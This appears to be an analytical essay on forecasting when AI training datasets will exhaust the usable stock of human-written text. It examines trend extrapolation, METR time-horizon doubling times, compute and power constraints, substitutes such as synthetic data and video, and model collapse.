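| Datasets grow as projected and reach the usable stock | Hit | Hit |
| Datasets grow as projected, but the usable stock proves much larger | Miss | Miss |
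| Datasets stop growing far below the stock | No result | Miss |
| Datasets pass 300 trillion tokens, mostly text written by AI models | Depends on what counts | Miss |

If the trend in dataset growth continues, little is left to test except the size of the stock. The forecast can therefore fail in only a few ways, and a defender can always say that the trend didn't continue. It is also unclear how much dataset growth would have to slow before the forecast no longer applied. Half the weight in the 2024 forecast is on a projection in which compute growth slows, so the forecast already partly allows for a moderate slowdown in dataset growth.

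Whether the 2022 forecast was right depends on what it is taken to predict. The training datasets for DBRX and Llama 3 passed its estimate of the high-quality stock, about 11 trillion tokens, in the spring of 2024, within a few months of both medians. The forecast was clearly right about when the largest dataset would reach the size of the estimated stock, but wrong if it is read as predicting when developers would run out of good text. They were using web text that the estimate mostly excluded, and they went on to build datasets more than twice as large.

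A standard rule for scoring intervals makes the difference visible. The score, where lower is better, is

interval score = width + (2/α) × (distance from the interval to the outcome)

where α is the probability left outside the interval, 0.1 for a 90% interval, and the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. With a crossing in the spring of 2024, the 2022 interval on the historical trend scores 2.2 years, which is just its width. With a crossing at the start of 2028, it scores about 47. An interval from 2023 to 2038 would have scored 15 in both cases. A forecaster who doubted the definition of usable text would have done better with the wide interval unless they were quite sure that the scorer would use the narrow definition.

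A more testable version of the 2024 forecast would fix the threshold and condition in advance. One example is that if any training run uses at least 5 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2032, a developer will by then have trained a language model on at least 100 trillion distinct tokens of public human text, which is about the median estimate of the distinct usable text available. Outsiders can estimate compute reasonably well, but the size of the dataset would be hard to verify because the developers most likely to reach 100 trillion tokens no longer publish such figures.

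One outcome, even a well-defined one, can't show whether a forecaster's 80% intervals are too narrow, since a good forecaster should miss one in five. That takes a series of forecasts. The 2024 forecast can still be updated as time passes. If no developer's training set had reached the size of the stock by October 2026, as the published datasets suggest, then about a fifth of the forecast's probability fell on dates that have already passed, and the median of the rest is close to 2029.

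### Questions to ask about a published date

Four questions catch most of these problems.

1. Which quantity does the date refer to? Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl holds 130 trillion tokens and the whole web, including private text, 3,100 trillion. At the historical growth rate, datasets would take about three and a half years to grow from one figure to the other, before any adjustment for quality.

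2. What probability does the range have? If the source gives none, nobody can score the range or compare it with another. It also helps to know whether a single year is the median or one end of an interval.

3. What does the forecast assume about developers? The main interval in the 2024 forecast, for example, does not allow for overtraining, which would bring the crossing forward.

4. Which other models of the problem did the forecasters leave out? The 2024 interval gives no weight to private messages becoming available, to AI-written text replacing human text, or to large models learning from pages that filters now remove. If such changes enlarged the usable stock by as much as the 2024 revision did, about 27-fold, the crossing would move from 2028 to around 2032 at the historical growth rate. Losing access to text has a smaller effect. If site owners withdrew 30% of the stock, the crossing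 would come only about five months earlier.

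## How far a short-run trend can be extended

The crossing date depends on growth rates that forecasters measured over some past period and carried forward. The calculations so far have treated each rate as fixed but not known exactly. In practice, growth also changes unpredictably. A company builds an enormous cluster, or a research result changes what everyone buys, and the next year's growth starts from the new level. As forecasts reach further ahead, their errors therefore grow faster than a fitted line suggests, and the histories of older technologies show roughly how much faster.

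### Why errors grow with distance

A fitted trend line treats an unusual year as a temporary departure. If datasets grew tenfold in one year, the line would still predict a return to the old path. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a different model for the cost of a technology, a random walk with drift:

log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + μ + noise

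The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the noise has a standard deviation K. In this model, each year's progress starts from wherever the previous year ended, so surprises accumulate and progress does not tend to return to a fixed trend line.

A forecaster who doesn't know μ can average the last m yearly changes and project that average h years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

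error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from future surprises and would remain even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. The h²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which pushes the forecast further off each year. The table gives the error variance in units of K².

| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 15 years of data |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 30 | 16.7 |
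| 20 | 100 | 46.7 |

With five years of data, a ten-year forecast has three times the error variance of a five-year one, so its typical error is about 1.7 times as large. Ten more years of data hardly improve a forecast for next year, but they halve the variance of a forecast for 20 years ahead.

A short record also makes K hard to estimate. Farmer and Lafond show that forecast errors, scaled by the estimated K, follow a Student t distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution. With only five yearly changes, a 95% interval should extend 2.8 standard errors on each side of the forecast instead of the usual 2.0.

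### How the model did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they took a past year as the starting point, fitted the model to the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

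The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in the plain model. Good years tended to follow good years, so deviations from the trend accumulated faster than they would with independent noise. Adding one parameter for this tendency made the model match the errors at almost every horizon. This match is weaker evidence for the model than an independent test would be, because Farmer and Lafond chose the parameter's value, 0.63, to fit those errors. When they estimated it directly from the cost records, they got about 0.25.

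They also found that longer windows forecast better. Errors shrank as they raised the window length m from 4 to 16, the largest value they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. Some of the records contain sharp changes of trend, which the model doesn't account for, and the measured errors include those that result. They conclude that such breaks do occur but are not common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

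This is encouraging for extrapolation, but the test was easier than a real forecast would be. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that improved over the whole record, which nobody could have known at the start. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They also studied costs rather than production, which they suspected strays from exponential growth more systematically. Training datasets and compute are more like production, since their growth depends on what companies can and will buy.

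Even so, Farmer and Lafond's results allow a rough check on the data forecast. They found that technologies that improved faster also had noisier records, and they fitted this relationship in two ways. For something that grows 2.4-fold a year, as training datasets have, the two fits give the noise, K, as 0.2 and 0.3 orders of magnitude. With 14 years of data, a four-year forecast has a standard error of 0.45 to 0.67 orders of magnitude, or 1.2 to 1.8 years of dataset growth. Uncertainty in the slope of the fitted line contributes only about 0.2 orders of magnitude over the same four years. Few of the 53 technologies changed that fast, so these values of K are uncertain, but they suggest that treating growth as steady leaves out more than half of the error in forecasts of future demand.

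Replacing time with some other driver of progress doesn't remove the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, compared time trends with Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production rises. It found that when one method missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The 2024 forecast's two projections of dataset size, one based on time and one on compute, would probably also fail together.

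### Six years of data or two

Using a longer window of data improves a forecast only if the growth rate stays the same. If the rate has recently changed, older data pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much the choice of window can matter. It gives doubling times over three windows for AI systems' time horizons, the length of the tasks they complete half the time.

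| Window | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 630 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 16,000 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.6 million times |

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Over five years, the slower trend would multiply that by 630, to about 3,400 hours, or 1.7 years of full-time work. The faster trend would multiply it by 1.6 million, to more than 4,000 years of work, which is too long for the measure to have any practical meaning. The projections from the two windows differ by a factor of five after one year and about 2,500 after five years.

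The intervals are wide even within one window. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Over five years, the slowest rate in that range gives 2,600-fold growth and the fastest gives 137,000-fold growth.

The fast rate also depends on which tasks METR uses. For the January 2026 update, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which implies about 110,000-fold growth in five years. Changing the tasks while keeping the same models raised this five-year extrapolation about fourteenfold, but it hardly changed the doubling time since 2019.

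The long window also has a measurement problem. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the trend since 2019 combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models.

The random-walk formula gives one reason to prefer the long window. If the underlying growth rate has been constant, a five-year forecast has an error variance of 17.5 K² when based on two years of data, and 8.7 K² when based on the nearly seven years since GPT-2. But if the growth rate jumped in 2024, the forecast from the long window will be wrong by more every year, and its smaller variance won't correct that error.

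Whether to trust the recent window depends on why growth sped up. From September 2024, developers began to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem before they answer. Reinforcement learning started at a tiny share of total compute, so companies could expand it very quickly for a while. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x/year* treats the faster pace as real and as a reason to expect advanced AI soon, but it also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. If that prediction holds, the recent rate is suitable for a one-year forecast but would make a five-year forecast too high.

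People who relied on the long trend have also had to revise their forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by someone who works at METR, notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and says software forecasts made only a month earlier were already "much too conservative". Growth at the rate since 2024 would imply more than 120 hours by then. Distinguishing between the two growth rates requires tasks that long, and in January METR warned that its suite had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do.

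Later results have changed the longer fits very little. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file, reports doubling times of about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023, including models up to April 2026. Another burst of fast progress has little effect on a seven-year average, so the long window is stable but would be slow to show a lasting change.

### Curves that grow faster than exponentially

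Shrinking doubling times could also mean that no single rate is right because growth is speeding up continuously. The timelines forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, gave considerable weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T, the time for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

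If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings takes less than ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 196 days, the time horizon would therefore become infinite after 5.4 years. After five years, it would already have grown by a factor of more than 30 million, about twenty times as much as with a steady 89-day doubling time.

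AI 2027 argues that the time-horizon curve must eventually bend upwards. People can work on projects of any length, so an AI system that matched them at everything would have an infinite time horizon. The step from one-month to two-month tasks may also require fewer new skills than the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that the assumption largely determines the forecast, because a curve of this kind reaches infinity on nearly the same date wherever it starts. The formula supports this. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away. If today's systems were a thousand times worse, it would be twenty doublings away. That would delay it by only 1.2 years on the accelerating curve, compared with more than five years on a steady exponential with the same initial doubling time.

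METR's data can't show whether growth in time horizons is accelerating or stepped up once in 2024 and then continued steadily, because either would produce shorter doubling times in later windows. For compute, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that a curve reaching infinity at a finite date fitted the largest models clearly worse than a plain exponential. If time horizons are accelerating, the cause would have to be better methods or a shift in how developers use compute, since compute has not been growing that way.

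The argument that the curve must eventually bend is plausible, but it doesn't show when the bend will come or justify a value as specific as 10%. A forecaster who finds it convincing would do better to put some probability on acceleration and spread that probability over many possible rates.

### OpenAI's 3.4 months

Training compute is an earlier example. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used to train well-known AI systems had grown 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year.

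OpenAI expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. It pointed out that the largest training runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

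Growth slowed almost immediately. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a note from 2021, reports that the compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. By 2021, a model on OpenAI's trend line would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

Later analysts, with more data, disagreed about what had happened. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers more than 100 systems and finds that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. It also describes a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, that used 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary ones. Compute in that group then doubled every ten months. A single line drawn through both groups would rise too steeply, because the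 very large models sit at the top right of the chart. The paper treats the split between the two groups as uncertain.

Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 with three times as much data. Among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at their release, it found that growth in compute slowed in about 2018, to 4.2-fold a year. This figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, which lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold a year.

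OpenAI's record ended with one of those two systems. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the estimated drift is the difference between the last observation and the first, divided by the number of years, so an outlier at the end of the record has the most influence. A five-year forecast from 2018 would have given growth of about 200,000 times at OpenAI's rate, compared with about 1,300 times at 4.2-fold a year.

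Epoch AI tentatively attributes the break to the end of a period of catching up. Before 2018, researchers had been using far less compute than they could get, and they scaled up quickly once they saw that bigger networks worked better. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. The fast trend could therefore last only as long as the spare capacity did. The recent expansion of reinforcement learning looks similar.

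The slower trend has held up better. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and fourfold growth a year from there gives 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25. However, Epoch AI chose the fourfold rate when it already knew about the later models. Data from before GPT-3 gave yearly growth of either 3.2-fold, for notable models in general, or 6.9-fold, for the largest ones. A forecaster in 2020 would therefore have predicted between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate is inside that range, but the range covers a factor of 15 after only three and a half years.

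### A new scaling law

The link between compute and data can also change. When Hoffmann's scaling law replaced Kaplan's in 2022, the recommended increase in training text for each tenfold increase in compute rose from about 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold.

Replacing Kaplan's scaling law with Hoffmann's would have moved a forecast of data exhaustion by years. One such forecast starts from GPT-3's 0.37 trillion tokens in 2020, assumes compute grows fivefold a year, and uses the later estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the effective stock. Under Kaplan's law, datasets grow about 1.5-fold a year and reach the stock in late 2035. Under Hoffmann's, they grow 2.2-fold a year and reach it in 2028.

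A forecaster who ignored scaling laws and looked only at the leading models of 2020 and 2021 would have done worse still. Dataset sizes were nearly flat in those years, so the projected curves would never have met. Nothing in the data pointed to what came next, because the cause was an experiment that nobody had yet published. An interval based on the scatter in past dataset sizes would have been too narrow to include the actual outcome.

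### A flagship model that used less

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. If that trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training on text, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

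Epoch AI attributes this to where compute was most useful. For most language models, developers had used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, as on post-training, the later work that shapes how a model answers. The new reasoning methods made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training achieves what had taken $200 million, with $2 million of post-training in both cases. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments than it could manage.

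This finding is an estimate because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute. The finding also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because experiments took up a growing share of compute. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The data forecast depends on pre-training compute, because pre-training is the stage that uses large amounts of human text. At a constant 20 tokens per parameter, a tenfold cut in pre-training compute reduces the text needed by a factor of 3.2. On the historical trend, datasets grow by that factor in about 16 months.

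Epoch AI expected the cut in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would soon make up much of the total budget and become as expensive to expand as pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said that shortages of good text or practice tasks could prevent this. Earlier, most state-of-the-art models had stayed within three times GPT-4's training compute for two and a half years, even as the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The best models were no longer the largest, so a forecaster now has to decide which of the two groups to base the trend on.

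None of these breaks came from a shortage of text, which could cause another.

### How much longer can compute grow?

Unlike trend extrapolations, forecasts of limits on compute start from what has to be built and paid for, and the latest ones concern money. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reported on 17 November that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, had cut its forecast for worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. The firm cited slower growth in new revenue at the leading AI developers, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States. Revenue matters because the case for continued growth depends on it. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that training runs costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 could pay for themselves because AI companies' revenue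 was tripling every year.

Customers may still want computing power when spending forecasts weaken. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) describes companies that rent out AI chips and have customers lined up for years. Sam Altman has suggested how forecasts can weaken while demand stays strong. He warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, which can open new data centres only at a limited pace (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*). If so, adding up the chipmakers' plans would overstate how much compute anyone will install.

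Power and construction are the more immediate problems. The Week's *Data centers* reported in October 2026 that Goldman Sachs estimates only half of planned data-centre capacity may be built in the near term. The article lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, weak grid connections, slow permits and local opposition. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for an Oracle project, and Oracle gave formal notice that events beyond its control might delay or cancel the project. Almost half of the planned capacity in the United States belongs to developers who have never built a data centre.

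Morgan Stanley's slightly less severe estimate is that American data-centre developers will be short of 34% of the power they need through 2028, or about 32 gigawatts, even after installing their own generators and fuel cells. The bank doesn't expect the shortfall to upset Nvidia's forecasts for 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, Broadcom Shielded From US Power Crunch; Memory Makers Exposed*. In June 2026 the consultancy Gartner had also said that access to power, rather than the supply of chips, could be the limit by 2030, according to Amir's *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (2026).

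Leading developers may still grow faster than the industry for some time. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would require 2.5-fold growth a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so Epoch AI expects the computing power of the leading developers to grow about fourfold in 2026. The planned capacity may arrive late, however, because the delays affect these companies' sites.

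OpenAI's own spending projections slow down towards 2030. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses them to adjust METR's trend, on the assumption that time horizons and compute grow in a fixed proportion:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, it would be 57% of its old rate on a logarithmic scale, and a seven-month doubling time would become about twelve months. The most distant milestones would be delayed the longest, since more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. This calculation makes the strong assumption that progress stays in fixed proportion to compute growth on that scale. GPT-5 is evidence against this over short periods, because it beat its predecessor on many tasks with less training compute.

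Construction times could slow growth in compute even if investors remain willing to fund it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long developers wait for each size of investment. They can rent up to about $30 million of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to invest and the first results. Investors want to see returns before they commit ten times as much, so these delays accumulate and push the projected date of a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

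Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a best guess based on thin evidence. Companies in a hurry can shorten the wait. xAI, for example, finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can also use a larger share of their chips for training, which Epoch AI thought could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in the total stock of chips had slowed.

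An older Epoch AI projection extended the trend up to early 2025. On that trend, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch AI considered the chips and money achievable and the power hardest to find, though developers could spread a training run over several sites.

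A delay and a lasting slowdown affect the crossing date very differently. Suppose developers get only half the compute they planned, as Goldman Sachs's estimate might suggest. They would need 29% less text under the square-root rule for compute-optimal training. If growth then resumed at its old pace, the crossing date would be about five months later.

The SemiAnalysis forecast would matter much more if it proved right. Nvidia's third-quarter revenue, $107.6 billion according to Fakti.bg, is equivalent to about $430 billion a year. Spending of $923 billion in 2030 would be a little over twice that, or growth of about 21% a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the average chip will become 1.35 times as efficient each year. If both rates held, the computing power that companies buy would grow about 1.6-fold a year, and the compute-optimal dataset for a developer with a constant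 share of it would grow by only 28% a year.

At that rate, a developer with 36 trillion tokens at the end of 2026, as many as Qwen3 was trained on, would reach 300 trillion in 2035. A developer with 90 trillion, roughly what the largest undisclosed runs might use, would reach it in 2031. The comparison is crude, because Nvidia is not the only chipmaker and part of its revenue comes from other products. But it puts the crossing three to seven years after the published median of 2028, with the same estimate of the supply of text.

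## How scarcity changes the trend being forecast

A slowdown in compute would delay the crossing even if text were plentiful. Scarcity could delay it too, because developers who can't find enough text will try to train on something else. Villalobos and colleagues predict that developers will spend much more on alternatives as data becomes scarce relative to compute, and they add: "we expect such efforts to succeed". Spelled out, the argument runs:

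1. Text becomes scarce relative to compute.
2. Additional data becomes more valuable to developers.
3. Developers shift money and research towards substitutes.
4. At least one substitute works well enough.
5. So AI progress continues after the crossing.

The evidence for scarcity, rising value and a shift in effort is fairly good. But the conclusion depends mostly on whether any substitute works well enough, and more research spending doesn't guarantee that.

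### Scarcity, value and effort

*Pre-training under infinite compute* estimates that web text grows 3% a year and pre-training compute grows fourfold a year. Even if compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, as the weaker spending forecasts imply, it would still grow much faster than text.

The best text runs short long before the total stock does, and some developers are already short of it. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, trained its two Laguna models on more than 30 trillion tokens each, about a tenth of the estimated effective stock. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), after the first model the team used a language model to rephrase its smaller high-quality datasets, so that they needed much less repetition. It also changed its filters to admit more varied web pages.

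The evidence that data is becoming more valuable is less direct. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that leading developers spent far more on compute than on data, and they expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. They also calculated that ten million people typing new text at 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 88 trillion tokens, almost as much as all the distinct usable text on the indexed web. Few people can compose at that speed all day, so the true cost would be higher, and Villalobos and colleagues doubt that paying people to write text for general training would ever be economical.

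Developers have moved towards substitutes for human-written text. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text (text written by a language model) for Arcee AI's model Trinity Large. This included about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Mellum2's developers used synthetic code to train their coding model in question answering, code review and translation between programming languages. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that synthetic code usefully complements code written by people, especially for smaller models.

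Developers are also shifting to synthetic text for reasons other than scarcity. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, points out that web pages contain little explicit reasoning, so developers generate examples of it. Synthetic text also gives them more control over what a model learns. They would probably use some even if the web were ten times larger.

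### How much time the substitutes could buy

The table gives a rough best case for each substitute. The times for larger models and private text are Villalobos and colleagues' estimates. The other times come from converting a measured or estimated gain into years of dataset growth at the historical rate of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year.

| Substitute | Estimated gain | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---:|
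| Larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens | Up to 100 times the compute, used optimally | 3–6 years |
| Closed platforms and private messages | Total raw text of about 3,000 trillion tokens | 1.5 years |
| Images and video | 1,650 trillion token-equivalents | 1.7 years |
| Better training methods | As good as 5.2 times the text | 1.9 years |
| Rewriting existing text | 2.3 times the effective tokens from repetition | 1 year |

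These times can't simply be added. Private text and video, for example, both enlarge the same total, so whichever arrives second increases it by a smaller proportion than it would have alone. Better training methods also overlap with larger models, since the best results use both.

### Larger models on the same text

A developer who has used all the text can still train a larger model on the same dataset. This is called "undertraining" because the model gets fewer tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal rule prescribes. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining can provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress plateaus.

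The limit follows from the scaling law. In a compute-optimal model, the terms for model size and data each account for about half of the loss that training can still remove. An infinitely large model would eliminate only the model-size term, halving the removable loss. With unlimited text, this loss falls in proportion to compute to the power of −0.15, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100 times as much compute.

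The returns to extra compute shrink quickly. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 for model size, the first tenfold increase in compute gives the equivalent of about 0.9 orders of magnitude of normal scaling, the second 0.5 and the third 0.3. Villalobos and colleagues therefore say that the gain requires two to three orders of magnitude more compute, and that it could keep progress going, at a slowing rate, for three to six years. Compute increases that much in 2.9 to 4.3 years if it grows fivefold annually, or 5 to 7.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold.

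A model 100 times the compute-optimal size would also cost about 100 times as much to run, which would rule out most commercial uses. Developers could avoid this running cost by training a small model to imitate the large one, a method called distillation.

The estimate assumes that a larger model never does worse on a fixed dataset, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* tested this with 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Strong weight decay fixed the problem, and the results then followed

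loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each increase in size now helped, but the plateau was close. At 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the compute-optimal size for so little text, the loss was already within 0.04 of its limit.

### Getting more from each token

*Pre-training under infinite compute* lowered that limit by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss predicted for combining many very large models. Distilling a group of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, into a single model of the same size kept 83% of the group's improvement.

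The 5.17 is an estimate for unlimited compute, so no actual training run would achieve the full gain. The experiments' scaling laws predict that the gain will persist with larger datasets. But 300 trillion tokens is 1.5 million times the amount of text in the main experiment, and an extrapolation that long could easily go wrong.

Villalobos and colleagues cite a historical estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.8. They don't know how much of this comes from better use of data, but they think it might be enough to make up for the end of dataset growth.

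To match the growth in datasets, which has been 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, nearly all of the 0.4 annual gain in training efficiency would have to come from better use of data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if half of the gain came from better use of data, a fixed dataset would become more useful by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Developers were already making these gains while their datasets grew, so the effective amount of data was increasing by 0.58 orders of magnitude a year. If datasets stopped growing and the gains continued at 0.2, it would increase at about a third of that pace. Efficiency would have to improve much faster than it has so far to keep up the old pace.

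### Private text, pictures and video

To estimate the amount of private text, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit each hold, then divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic to get a total for all platforms. Dividing Facebook's 100 trillion tokens by its 3.6% share gives about 3,000 trillion tokens, while dividing Reddit's 0.6 trillion by its 0.44% share gives 140 trillion. They use the average, 760 trillion, which is accurate only to about a factor of ten because individual results differ by a factor of twenty.

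The estimate for messaging apps mistakenly converts the average WhatsApp message in the sample it uses from 5.66 words to 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, the average should be about 7 tokens, so the estimate is too low by more than a third. Correcting it would delay the crossing slightly more, if developers could use the messages at all.

No single company could use most of this text. If Meta trained on everything in the Facebook estimate, that text would add a fifth to the 510 trillion raw tokens of the indexed web. If it were as useful as web pages, it would delay Meta's crossing by about two and a half months. The published delay of a year and a half assumes that one developer can use all of the text.

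The figures for images and video are weaker still, because nobody knows how many tokens of text a picture is worth. One study puts the information in an image at about three tokens or more, while image-processing systems often use hundreds per image. Villalobos and colleagues use a geometric mean of about 30. If the true value is between 3 and 300, the estimate of 300 trillion token-equivalents for images could range from 30 trillion to 3,000 trillion.

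The published estimate for video is based on counting each second as one image, but its inputs don't give its result. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 0.95 trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads come to about 280 trillion tokens, not the reported 100 trillion. The estimate is also based on the assumption that YouTube has 7% of all video because it has 7% of internet traffic, so the total should be about 4,000 trillion tokens, three times the published 1,350 trillion. The published total matches 10 tokens a second. If only the speech is useful, about 3 tokens a second is more realistic and gives a total of about 400 trillion.

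Villalobos and colleagues conclude that current images and video aren't plentiful enough to prevent a bottleneck. But cameras can produce new material far faster than people can write. If all 7 billion image sensors made in 2020 recorded continuously for a year, they would produce more than 1,000 times the existing stock of video. Genomics and astronomy also have datasets equivalent to about a million trillion tokens, but much of that data is redundant or noisy, and it is unclear how much a language model could learn from it.

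### What happens when models learn from models

Language models can write as much text as anyone will pay for. The best-known objection to training on this text is "model collapse", in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the one before.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed this with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles and had it continue every passage, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process for several generations. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When they also trained every generation on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

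When each model trains on the previous one's output, rare material disappears first, even if every model learns its data perfectly. Suppose a fact appears once in a large collection, and a model generates a new collection of the same size, drawing each item with the correct probability. By chance, the fact will be missing about 37% of the time, and the next model then can't learn it or pass it on. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

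However, developers usually keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The loss rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but it stayed the same or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

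They also explained the difference with a simpler mathematical model. If data accumulates, the error that generation i adds is proportional to 1/i², because new synthetic data makes up a shrinking share of the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error has a limit. If each generation instead trains on a larger but entirely synthetic dataset, the added error shrinks only as 1/i, and the total grows without limit, though slowly.

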